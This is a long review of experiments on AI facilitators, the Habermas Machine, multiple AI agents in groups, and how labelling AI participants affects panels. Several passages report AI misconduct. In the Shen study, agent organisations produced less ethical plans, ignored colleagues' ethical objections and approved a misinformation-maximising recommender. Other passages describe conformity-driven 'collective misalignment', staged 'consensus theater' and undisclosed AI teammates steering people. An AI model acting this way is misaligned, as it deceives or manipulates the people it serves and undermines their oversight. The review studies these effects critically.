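Parisi and colleagues report that people preferred to have an AI facilitator, but the preference may be less one-sided than it sounds. Each group had a facilitator in two of its three rounds, so people choosing a favourite round at random would pick one with a facilitator two-thirds of the time. Among those who preferred no facilitator, 239 responses mentioned how well the group already agreed. If each response came from a different person, at least 35 per cent of the 675 participants preferred no facilitator. People who cared more about the outcome were more likely to want a facilitator.

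Those who liked the facilitators often called them inclusive, but the other measures did not improve:

| | No AI | Summarising AI | Principles-based AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Turns taken by the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance in their turns | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Words written by the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Words written by the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |

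Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The warning is fair for anyone who judges a facilitator by satisfaction surveys, particularly as the summarising AI wrote more than the three people combined. But people already rated their sense of being heard at 4.5 out of 5, so the rating had little room to rise. Counting turns also doesn't show whether a quiet member said something that mattered.

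In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, the AI did improve inclusion by a different measure, raising the share of groups in which everyone contributed a fact. Members there had facts that others lacked, so a quiet person who spoke up had something to add, whereas everyone in the charity task had read the same descriptions. A grant panel is more like the Alsobay experiment, and would learn more from tracking whose facts came up than from counting speaking turns.

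None of these experiments included a professional facilitator. Alsobay and colleagues used ordinary participants as facilitators, and they did no better than the AI. Parisi and colleagues reasonably argue that nobody hires a professional for a five-minute discussion. A panel that meets once a year to award a large sum might well hire one, but these experiments don't show whether it should choose a professional or an AI.

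### A facilitator that says less

A common complaint about the facilitators was that they interrupted. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had an AI work out its own facilitation rules from recorded conversations and the participants' comments on them. The rules were mostly about restraint. The facilitator should stay silent while people are talking quickly, put one question to one person, and ask questions instead of offering sets of numbers that could anchor the group.

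In 462 new conversations, this facilitator sent an average of 4.0 messages, compared with 5.3 from facilitators whose instructions people had written. Participants' ratings of friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 out of 5. Liu and colleagues conclude that outcomes stayed about the same, but that is less certain. Among groups that had to agree on a charity, the share that did so fell from 88.2 to 83.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval for the change of about −12 to +4 percentage points. The two sets of conversations also came from separate studies with different people, so the quieter facilitator may not have caused the differences.

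### The Habermas Machine

An earlier system avoids interruptions altogether, because its users never talk to one another. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about public discussion in democracies. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it produces a statement for a small group:

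1. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and members then rank the leading drafts themselves.
5. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write and rank revised versions.

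The voting rule favours a draft that beats every other draft in head-to-head comparisons. Suppose the system predicts these rankings for the grant reviewers:

| Draft | Clinician | Statistician | Patient representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund B | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Fund B if its team publishes all its data | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| Fund A | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |

The second draft beats each of the others by two to one. If the model wrongly predicts that the patient representative would rather fund B without conditions, the first draft wins instead, also by two to one. One mistaken prediction can therefore move a condition down the list before anyone has voted. Members can restore it in later rounds if they notice it is missing.

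The research involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. A modest majority, about 56 per cent, preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were people playing that role, not professionals. Groups were less divided after using the system, but not after simply sharing opinions.

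According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the Habermas Machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements gave minorities more weight than that. Other systems may give minorities too little weight. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time, and every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. A panel therefore cannot assume that another AI mediator will protect a lone dissenter as the Habermas Machine did.

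Some other work supports AI mediation. In *Beyond Moderation*, an AI wrote consensus statements between rounds of an online political discussion and suggested what to discuss next. Participants preferred these conversations, especially those who began with extreme views. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive conversation an AI that suggested rewordings. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and neither changed their position on the policy. So an AI can apparently improve a conversation without moving people towards a particular view.

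Critics object to the goal of agreement itself. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that the Habermas Machine overrates agreement, keeps participation private and reduces people's role to writing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a similar objection by Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Even *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which supports such systems, warns of premature consensus and says researchers should evaluate the quality of the discussion instead of users' satisfaction.

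In the hidden profile, all three reviewers on the grant panel start out preferring B. A system that looks for the statement they are most likely to endorse will probably choose one that supports B, even if their written opinions contain all six scattered facts in favour of A. The panel might do better to use only the first step, in which everyone writes privately, and then go through the facts together before anyone drafts a statement.

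## Choosing how many AI participants to include

Copying an AI costs almost nothing, so a panel of three people could easily add three or even thirty AI members. Most of the experiments described so far involved a single AI, and their results may not hold for several. Research on the question began with much simpler programs, usually called bots.

### A few random bots

*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) tested whether bots could help people coordinate. The study placed 4,000 participants in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Every player chose one of three colours, and the group won if no two neighbours had the same colour. Players saw only their neighbours' colours and had five minutes.

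Groups often got stuck when every player had the best colour available, given their neighbours' choices, but two neighbours somewhere still clashed. Someone then had to make a choice that looked like a mistake. In some groups, three bots replaced three people. The bots chose the colour that caused the fewest clashes, but some of them picked at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time.

Shirado and Christakis tried nine combinations of how randomly bots acted and their position in the network, and only one clearly helped. When bots with 10 per cent randomness held the best-connected positions, 17 of 20 groups solved the problem, compared with 20 of 30 groups without bots. The median time fell from 232 to 103 seconds. With nine comparisons, a p-value of 0.015 is not very strong evidence, although a joint test also found differences among the conditions. Bots that never acted randomly made the people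 around them less random too, so clashes lasted longer. Bots with 30 per cent randomness unsettled the whole network. In a further experiment, 340 people knew that they were playing with bots, and the results were similar.

Bots can also help by changing who interacts with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people played a game in which they could contribute to a common good. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent.

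Random votes would not help a grant panel, because one project may be better than another, while in the colour game no colour was better than the others. The nearest equivalent for a panel might be an AI that occasionally suggests an option nobody has considered, such as splitting the money. Every group with bots in the colour game had three of them, so we can't tell from the experiment whether two or six would have worked better.

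### Changing the share of AI agents

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, published in September 2026, varied the number of AI participants. Groups of 24 had to agree on a description of a tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired everyone at random, and each partner wrote one English sentence about the figure. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. The human players, students at Chinese universities, knew that a partner might be an AI but not how many AIs there were.

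The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity between all pairs of sentences in the last round:

| Share of AI agents | People | Agents | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

Consensus was slightly stronger with a few agents, but much weaker when agents made up a third or a half of the group. It recovered when they made up three-quarters, but the descriptions were of a different kind. The group with three agents ended up with words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 wrote about a "triangle", a "square" and something "asymmetrical". The final descriptions were scored from 0 to 1 on how much they compared the figure to something in the real world. They scored 0.80 in the group with three agents and 0.05 in the group with 18.

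The researchers also traced who introduced the words and ideas that lasted. When agents made up a third of the group, the researchers report that they contributed 60.7 per cent of the final words. This figure is adjusted for the size of each side, so 50 per cent would mean that agents and people contributed equally in proportion to their numbers. If the adjusted score were the same for every word, agents would account for about 44 per cent of the early uses, which is still more than their third of the group. Their adjusted share of the lasting ideas was lower, at about 36 per cent. When agents made up three-quarters of the group, they contributed all of the ideas that lasted.

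### Why the agents prevailed

The agents' first sentences were much more alike than the people's because all the agents ran on the same model. The agents also changed their wording less in the early rounds, while people adopted more from their partners. In the averaging models, a participant gains influence by changing little while others adjust, and here many such participants started with nearly the same wording.

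In a questionnaire afterwards, people were at first less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, but more willing if it was close to what the rest of the group was writing. These two tendencies conflicted as the number of agents grew, because the typical sentence in the group came to be an agent's. In the group with 18 agents, people were more willing to adopt sentences they attributed to an AI. They also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did.

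That looks like compliance, but the researchers paid people up to 100 yuan in total for matching their partners, so someone who thought "rabbit" was the better description still had a good reason to write "triangle".

Three further groups, each with eight agents and 16 people, tested the explanation by changing the agents. The last column divides the agents' contribution to ideas by their contribution to words:

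| Agents | Consensus | Ideas relative to words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate their partners | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own wording | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Smaller, weaker model | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Stubborn agents had more influence over ideas but made agreement harder. The group with the weaker model, which could not keep its wording consistent from one round to the next, reached a stronger consensus than the all-human group. So the same share of agents can disrupt a group or leave it closely agreed, depending on how the agents behave. A charity that replaced its AI members with a newer model might get a very different panel without changing the number of AI members.

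### One group for each share

The experiment had 127 human participants, exactly enough to fill the human places in its eight groups of 24, so each condition had only one group. The paper calculated its small p-values as if each group's members were independent observations, although they had spent 40 rounds copying one another. If one talkative student with an odd idea had disrupted the group with eight agents, the results would look the same as if the number of agents had caused the disruption.

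The way the researchers measured consensus may also explain part of the pattern. Suppose people and agents formed two camps that never influenced each other. Let two people's sentences have a similarity of 0.7, two agents' 0.9, and a person's and an agent's 0.3. Averaging over all the pairs gives:

| Share of AI agents | Pairs of one person and one agent | Pairs of two agents | Consensus with two separate camps | Measured consensus |
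|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 23% | 1% | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 46% | 10% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 52% | 24% | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 39% | 55% | 0.65 | 0.73 |

I chose these similarities as an illustration, but they show that consensus can fall and recover even if nobody persuades anybody. At 75 per cent, more than half of the pairs consist of two agents, who agreed from the start. Separate evidence indicates that people did move towards the agents' wording, though at 75 per cent it comes from only six people. The rise at 12.5 per cent is harder to explain without persuasion, since two separate camps would have produced a fall.

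All the agents came from one family of models, Qwen, and everyone described the same figure. Apart from the small payments, nothing depended on the result. A grant panel has to establish facts and decide which project gets funded, and its members may care a great deal about the outcome. The paper suggests that a moderate share of agents could help with brainstorming by delaying agreement, but disagreement about what to call a shape is not necessarily useful. The results also don't justify treating 12.5 per cent as a target for a charity. A panel of three people and one AI is 25 per cent AI, a share the experiment did not test, and everyone on the panel hears everyone else.

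### Three agents and one person

Asch found that three people who agreed had nearly as much effect as a larger majority. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect with AI. People felt more pressure and changed their opinions more when they talked to several agents than when they talked to one, even though the content was the same. A panel that divides one AI's arguments among three named agents may therefore make those arguments more influential.

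Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, varied how far the agents agreed. Each of 127 people discussed two statements with three agents running on GPT-4o. One was a matter of opinion, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip, and the other a matter of fact, such as whether koalas are bears. There were three conditions:

- In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout.
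- In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed.
- In the diffusion condition, one agent opposed the participant at first, and the other two joined it in the third and fourth rounds.

On matters of opinion, the conditions hardly differed. On matters of fact, people moved furthest from their first answer when all three agents opposed them. But Lee and Lee measured movement in either direction. In the majority condition, 24 per cent of people moved consistently towards the agents, 17 per cent moved consistently further away, and the rest went back and forth. The share who switched sides at least once on the factual statement was 46 per cent with a majority, 37 per cent with diffusion and 26 per cent with a minority, but the difference was not statistically significant.

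Lee and Lee also tried to separate compliance from conversion by asking people after each discussion whether they had answered differently from what they believed, and whether their beliefs had changed. The answers did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Lee and Lee suggest that a lone dissenting agent can produce slower and deeper change, as the psychologist Serge Moscovici argued for human minorities. This is possible, but their evidence is some people's gradual movement and written comments. Comparing public answers with private ones, or asking people again a week later, would have tested conversion better, but the experiment did neither, and people had no human audience to please.

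Participants rated the agents as more trustworthy in the minority condition than in the majority condition. This difference may not show how dissent affects trust, because the rating averaged all three agents and two of them agreed with the participant. In the majority condition, some people became suspicious, and one wrote, "It looked coordinated or scripted." *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, recommends showing users whether agents share tools, memory or sources. It also warns of "consensus theater", in which a system stages agreement among agents to steer people.

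### How agents influence one another

If a panel has several AI members, they also read one another's messages. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied how agents choose between two options when they have no reason to prefer either. Each agent started with a random opinion. The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of everyone else's opinions and asked it to choose again.

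An equation from the physics of magnets describes most models' choices quite well. In the later version, which allows for a preference, the chance that an agent picks the first option is

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here *m* is the share of agents who back the first option minus the share who back the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force *β* describes how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is their built-in bias towards the first option, which was zero in the 2024 experiments.

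Suppose 60 per cent of the group backs one option, so *m* is 0.2. With a majority force of 1, the next agent picks that option about 60 per cent of the time, which keeps the split about the same. The figure rises to 69 per cent with a force of 2 and 77 per cent with a force of 3. When the force is above 1, each choice tends to enlarge the majority, and the group moves towards agreement.

In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. All of these models are now old. Most models followed the majority less in larger groups, and full agreement became unlikely above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduced this pattern and attributes the limit to how well agents read the list of opinions. Agents recognised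 a three-to-one majority in a list of any length, but had more trouble with a narrow majority in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues had found that models had no great difficulty with simple counting, so the cause is uncertain. This matters little for a panel, because its list of opinions would be short.

Following the majority is useful when agents only need to agree, but less so when there is a correct answer. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports follow-up work in which the same tendency led models to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values.

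### When an early majority locks in

One of these follow-ups, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on questions where the models do have a bias. It covered nine models and 100 pairs of opposing positions. In one case, 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B chose between classifying people by gender self-identification and by biological sex. From an even split, they always settled on self-identification. When 70 per cent started with biological sex, some runs settled on each position. When 90 per cent did, virtually every run settled on biological sex, which the agents never chose from an even split.

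This did not happen with every question. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always returned to renewable energy. The equation predicts which questions allow a group to get stuck. These made up more than 60 per cent of the pairs for Gemma, 60 per cent for the Gemini model in the study and 30 per cent for ChatGPT.

De Marzo and colleagues call these outcomes "misaligned", meaning that the group ended up against its own bias. Whether that is bad depends on whether the bias was good. They also warn that a small number of hostile agents can tip a group permanently, even if those agents later leave. In their main example, though, it took 35 stubborn agents to tip a group of 50, which is not a small number.

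An early majority could sway a hiring decision. Suppose a company has a large group of AI agents compare two job candidates, and the agents have a majority force of 2 and a bias of 0.1 towards the stronger candidate. If they are evenly split, the next agent picks the stronger candidate 60 per cent of the time. If the first answers happen to favour the weaker candidate by 70 to 30, that falls to 23 per cent. Once support for the stronger candidate drops below about 40 per cent, the equation predicts that the group will drift until about 97 per cent of agents back the weaker one. It may then stay there for a very long time, even though every agent still has a slight bias towards the stronger candidate.

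The agents in these simulations saw only a list of opinions, whereas a hiring or grant panel would also exchange reasons. Those reasons could help the panel choose the stronger candidate, but they could also make its decision worse. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues), an agent made a final decision after hearing from its peers. Its judgement got worse when more of them opposed it, and it could also be misled by peers who seemed more expert, argued at greater length or used persuasive rhetoric.

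### Agents with different jobs

A charity might try to avoid needless agreement by giving each agent its own job, such as searching for published trials, checking the budget or drafting the recommendation. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested such arrangements at Anthropic by comparing a single agent with an organisation of agents on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. In ten, a consultancy advised a client on a problem such as how a bank could increase its profits. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

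On the consultancy tasks, organisations running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher than single agents for business value, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.48 lower for ethics. The ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. Single agents refused more of the tasks, which raised their ethics scores, but leaving out refusals removed only about a fifth of the difference. Human raters who did not know which system wrote each proposal also rated the organisations' work as less ethical.

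The transcripts suggest two causes. When a manager agent split up a task, each agent considered only its own part, and nobody was responsible for whether the whole plan was acceptable. Objections also failed to spread. In the consultancy, agents ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent that had written a more balanced method still approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, so a second agent's approval may add little.

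Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and various reporting lines. Size and reporting lines had little effect on the gap in ethics scores between organisations and single agents. The choice of model mattered much more. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed at 0.14 on the news recommender. The GPT models showed no overall gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. All of these models date from 2025, and the researchers chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict. The results therefore show that testing one agent is not enough to find out how several will behave together, but not that organisations of agents generally behave worse.

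The risk for the charity is that the agent checking the budget notices a patient safety problem and the agent drafting the recommendation leaves it out. The reviewers would then read a polished draft that several agents had apparently checked.

### Several copies, one opinion

Agents can also sound as if they disagree when their views differ very little. *Can LLMs deliberate?* simulated 1,980 discussions among groups of five agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The quality of discussion was about the same as in human groups (2.94 compared with 2.98), but the agents' diversity of perspectives was much lower (6.5 compared with 18.8). The agents' views spread out a little during discussion, while human views drew closer together, so conformity during the discussion is unlikely to explain the agents' low diversity. They probably had little to begin with, like the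 agents who described the tangram.

Copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to have the same knowledge gaps and make the same mistakes. Giving them different names, personalities or job titles may change what they write without removing these shared gaps and mistakes.

The effect on a panel depends on how it counts their opinions. Suppose again that three reviewers have independent errors and an expected squared error of 100 each. The charity adds AIs that are just as accurate, and whose errors are independent of the reviewers', and takes the average of all the scores. The table gives the expected squared error of that average, borrowing Li and Hai's correlations of 1 for copies of one model and 0.6 for models from different families:

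| AIs added | Copies of one model | Models from different families | Fully independent AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 28.0 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 43.8 | 31.3 | 12.5 |

Adding one AI to a panel of three human reviewers helps as much as adding a fourth. Adding a second copy of the same AI makes the panel's score worse, and a third cancels the benefit of the first, because the copies' shared opinion then has half of the total weight. Using models from different families is less harmful, but a second AI still improves the average by only 0.2.

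Voting has the same problem. If each of the three reviewers independently approves 20 per cent of bad grants, a majority will approve 10.4 per cent. Adding two copies of an AI with the same error rate leaves that figure unchanged, whereas adding two more independent reviewers would cut it to 5.8 per cent. Four copies would always outvote the three people, so 20 per cent of bad grants would pass.

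A much more accurate AI would deserve more weight than one reviewer. The charity should decide openly how much weight to give it, since the number of copies doesn't measure its accuracy. The charity can still consult several models if it counts them as one participant. In the example, averaging the scores of five models from different families and counting the average as a fourth reviewer's score gives an expected squared error of 23.0. This is slightly lower than the error with one model, and much lower than the error when each of the five counts as a separate reviewer.

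A second copy of the same model can still be useful if it reads different material, such as published trials. The panel would gain the facts the second copy found, but should treat the two recommendations as coming from a single source.

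## Deciding how an AI is labelled and whom it represents

Once a charity has chosen how many AI participants to include, it must decide what to tell the panel about them. It can disclose that a participant is an AI or leave people to guess. It can also present the AI as acting for itself or for a particular person. Together these choices give four arrangements:

| | The AI acts for itself | The AI acts for the statistician |
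|---|---|---|
| The panel knows | A member called "AI reviewer" | A member called "AI delegate for the statistician" |
| The panel does not know | A member called "Kevin" | Messages under the statistician's own name |

Researchers have tested something close to each of these, though not all in one experiment.

### What a label costs

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested the two disclosed arrangements with 2,234 people in the United States. Groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could settle a round by agreeing on a split and holding it for ten seconds, and a player outside the deal got nothing. Each point was worth £0.255 at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes.

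Players could not talk. They saw each opponent labelled "Human" or "AI", but humans made every move and no player knew their own label. Any difference in earnings therefore came from how players treated the labels.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 a round and players labelled human earned £0.879, so the AI label reduced earnings by about 18 per cent. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds, although everyone kept the same partners and could see how those partners played.

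The AI label mostly moved money from the player who had it to the other two. When all three players had human labels, each earned £0.805. When one had an AI label, that player earned £0.659, 25 per cent less than the £0.882 each of the others earned, and the group's total stayed at about £2.42. A grant panel with one AI delegate resembles the group with one AI-labelled player.

An AI-labelled player could lose money by being left out of a deal or by getting worse terms within it:

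| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when in the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Godazgar and colleagues split the gap by multiplying the difference in each row by the average of the other row. The difference in inclusion, 4.7 percentage points, times average earnings of £0.935 gives £0.044, or 29 per cent of the gap. The difference in earnings, £0.123, times an average inclusion rate of 85.9 per cent gives £0.106, or 71 per cent. An organisation that checked only whether everybody was included in the deal would miss most of the disadvantage. In earlier experiments with the same game, women also earned less, but mostly because others left them out.

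### Unequal terms that everyone accepts

All three players joined the deal in 58 per cent of the settled rounds with complete records. Even when all three joined, AI-labelled players earned £0.117 less.

No single player in this game had a veto, so unanimity may not mean that everyone found the split acceptable. If two players settle on five points each and leave two for the third, the third can take two points or refuse and probably get nothing. The third player could offer one of the others a better deal, but has only ten seconds to do it.

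The last player to join a unanimous deal received about 2.6 points fewer than the first. But AI-labelled players were no more likely to join last, and they still received about 0.55 points fewer after the researchers adjusted for the order of joining. The difference was already present in the opening offers. When human-labelled players faced one opponent with each label, they first offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. AI-labelled players, who did not know their own label, offered 3.2 and 2.6.

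The experiment doesn't show why people offered less. They may have expected an AI to accept less, or thought that it deserved less.

An AI label does not always have this effect. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people in a cooperation game gave similar ratings for trust, fairness and cohesion whether or not a teammate was labelled as an AI. Those players saw only anonymous group totals, so they could not easily single out the AI, whereas negotiators can see who gets what in every offer.

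### Saying that the AI acts for someone

Half of the bargaining groups read that some players might be AI agents trained on human play. The other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. The gap was similar under both descriptions, £0.160 with the first and £0.148 with the second, even though one might expect people to be more generous when a person would receive the money. In the researchers' model, delegation reduced the gap by £0.007, a difference far from statistically significant.

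A difference that is not significant may still exist, so Godazgar and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. They had set the smallest such difference at 0.2 standard deviations, or £0.071. To pass the test, the 90 per cent interval for the effect of delegation had to lie entirely between −£0.071 and +£0.071. It ran from −£0.072 to +£0.057, so the test narrowly failed (p = 0.051). The test passes easily if the limits are based on the larger standard deviation of earnings in single rounds, which widens them to £0.118 either way.

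Even a pass would have left much uncertain, because £0.071 is nearly half of the whole gap. The data are consistent with the delegate label making no difference, but also with it almost halving the penalty. A real panel might respond more strongly than these players, who read only that a stranger "might have" delegated, whereas the clinician knows the statistician and will have to work with them again.

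The experiment has other limits. Nearly a third of the roughly 3,250 people who joined a group are missing from the analysis, and the paper does not report whether dropout differed by label. Players could not explain their offers, whereas an AI delegate on a grant panel could. About 9 per cent of players said they had doubted that the "AI" players were AI, which probably made the measured gap smaller.

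### Adviser, coach or delegate

*Choose Your Agent* tested AI that helps a person negotiate without the other side knowing. Its 243 participants, in groups of three, traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, so a good trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change.
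- A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A delegate made the move, and the player could not veto it.

On every turn, players could also act without the AI. The next table shows each group's gains as a share of the most it could have gained. Groups without AI averaged 0.537.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
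| Change in the group's gains | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Value of an accepted trade, AI-assisted offer | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Value of an accepted trade, player's own offer | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The remaining 21 per cent of players wanted no AI. Players who chose the adviser often said they liked to stay in control, and those who chose the delegate liked having less to do.

Groups with the delegate gained about 16 per cent more, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the three comparisons (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so groups were not randomly assigned to have AI or not.

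*Choose Your Agent* attributes the delegate's advantage to a "human filter" that weakens the AI's proposals in the other two games. Players changed 29 per cent of the adviser's offers, and they reduced the size of the trade more often than they increased it. Only 31 per cent changed their own offer after hearing from the coach.

The table gives a reason to doubt this explanation. Accepted AI-assisted offers were worth nearly as much in adviser games as in delegate games, and their numbers were similar (158 and 160). Nearly nine-tenths of the delegate games' advantage over the adviser games in the total value of accepted trades came from offers that players made without AI. Delegates may have encouraged other players to make bolder offers. Alternatively, good bargainers may have been especially reluctant to hand over control, which would raise the average quality of the offers people made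 themselves. *Choose Your Agent* discusses both possibilities but cannot separate them. The AI also took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider what the adviser or coach had said.

When nobody could see who was using a delegate, access to one raised each player's own gains by about 16 per cent, though again not significantly. In the bargaining experiment, visibly labelling the delegate reduced gains by about 17 per cent. The games are too different for a charity to subtract one figure from the other, but disclosure could plausibly cancel much of what a person gains by delegating.

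A deal that looks good on paper may also be wrong for the person the AI represents. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain for fictional people, shows that reaching an agreement does not prove that an agent represented its person faithfully. If the statistician's delegate accepts B this year in return for A next year, the panel has an agreement, but the statistician may think B is unsafe. *Choose Your Agent* proposes a veto window, in which the delegate's move takes effect unless the person cancels it within a set time. Participants in the experiment did not have this option. A panel that negotiates by email over several days could easily add it, though a statistician who checks every message will save less time.

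### When nobody mentions the AI

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put undisclosed AI teammates into ten-minute text discussions. Their 905 participants worked in 572 groups of three on one of three tasks: ranking items for survival in the cold, discussing a dilemma about a self-driving car, or inventing a film plot. Some groups were all human, and others had one or two AI members. Every group member appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and the researchers did not mention AI until after the discussion.

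The AI members wrote casually and made small mistakes. Supportive ones encouraged people and looked for consensus, while contrarian ones questioned assumptions and disagreed.

Afterwards, participants said whether each teammate was human or AI, or that they were not sure. They labelled 30.8 per cent of the AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6 per cent of the humans, so they did only slightly better than chance.

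The AI's manner affected the groups anyway. The table shows how groups of two people and one AI differed from all-human groups, in standard deviations. Psychological safety is the feeling that you can speak up or take a risk without suffering for it. Raters who did not know which groups had AI members scored discussion quality.

| | Supportive AI | Contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.67 |
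| Quality of discussion | +0.59 | −0.86 |

The statistical model allowed effects to differ between tasks, so these figures may describe one task and not the average of all three.

The survival task had an expert solution, and participants ranked the items alone before and after the discussion. Those who worked with one contrarian AI improved by 0.88 standard deviations more than those in all-human groups. A panel that judged this AI by how the meeting felt would probably have removed it despite this improvement.

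Yan and colleagues conclude that disclosure alone is not enough, partly because the main effects remained after they allowed for how well each person detected the AI. Their experiment can't establish this, because they told nobody about the AI beforehand. Guessing at the end that a group member was an AI is different from knowing it when that member first objects. The effects on safety and satisfaction also varied with people's ability to detect AI, so knowing from the start might have changed the results. A better test would be to tell half of the groups about the AI at the start.

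### How an AI weighs what people tell it

An AI that summarises a discussion or scores an application must also weight its sources, and how those sources are labelled can affect the weights. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, gave ChatGPT-4 two predictions at a time, along with each source's previous performance, and asked it for its own prediction. They labelled each source as a human, a machine-learning algorithm or unknown. Their measure resembles the weight of advice, but splits 100 per cent between the two predictions according to how close ChatGPT-4's own prediction is to each.

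When the two sources were similarly accurate, a human label lowered the weight the AI gave a source by 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points compared with an unknown source. The reduction was about 2.5 points when a human with larger errors came second. An algorithm label made no clear difference. These effects are small, since a 1.5-point change in weight moves the answer by 0.3 when the predictions are 40 and 60. Feng and colleagues also say that the AI penalized human errors more than algorithmic ones, but in their regression each unit of error reduced an algorithm's weight slightly more than a human's.

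Newer models seem to have less of this bias. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed models ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, then had them bet on one source. One source was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. In 2024, models reported more trust in human experts but tended to bet on the algorithm. The researchers' regression implies that the smaller models picked the better source about 78 per cent of the time when it was the algorithm and 31 per cent when it was the human. In a repeat of the test in January 2026, with models including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the figures were about 98 and 93 per cent.

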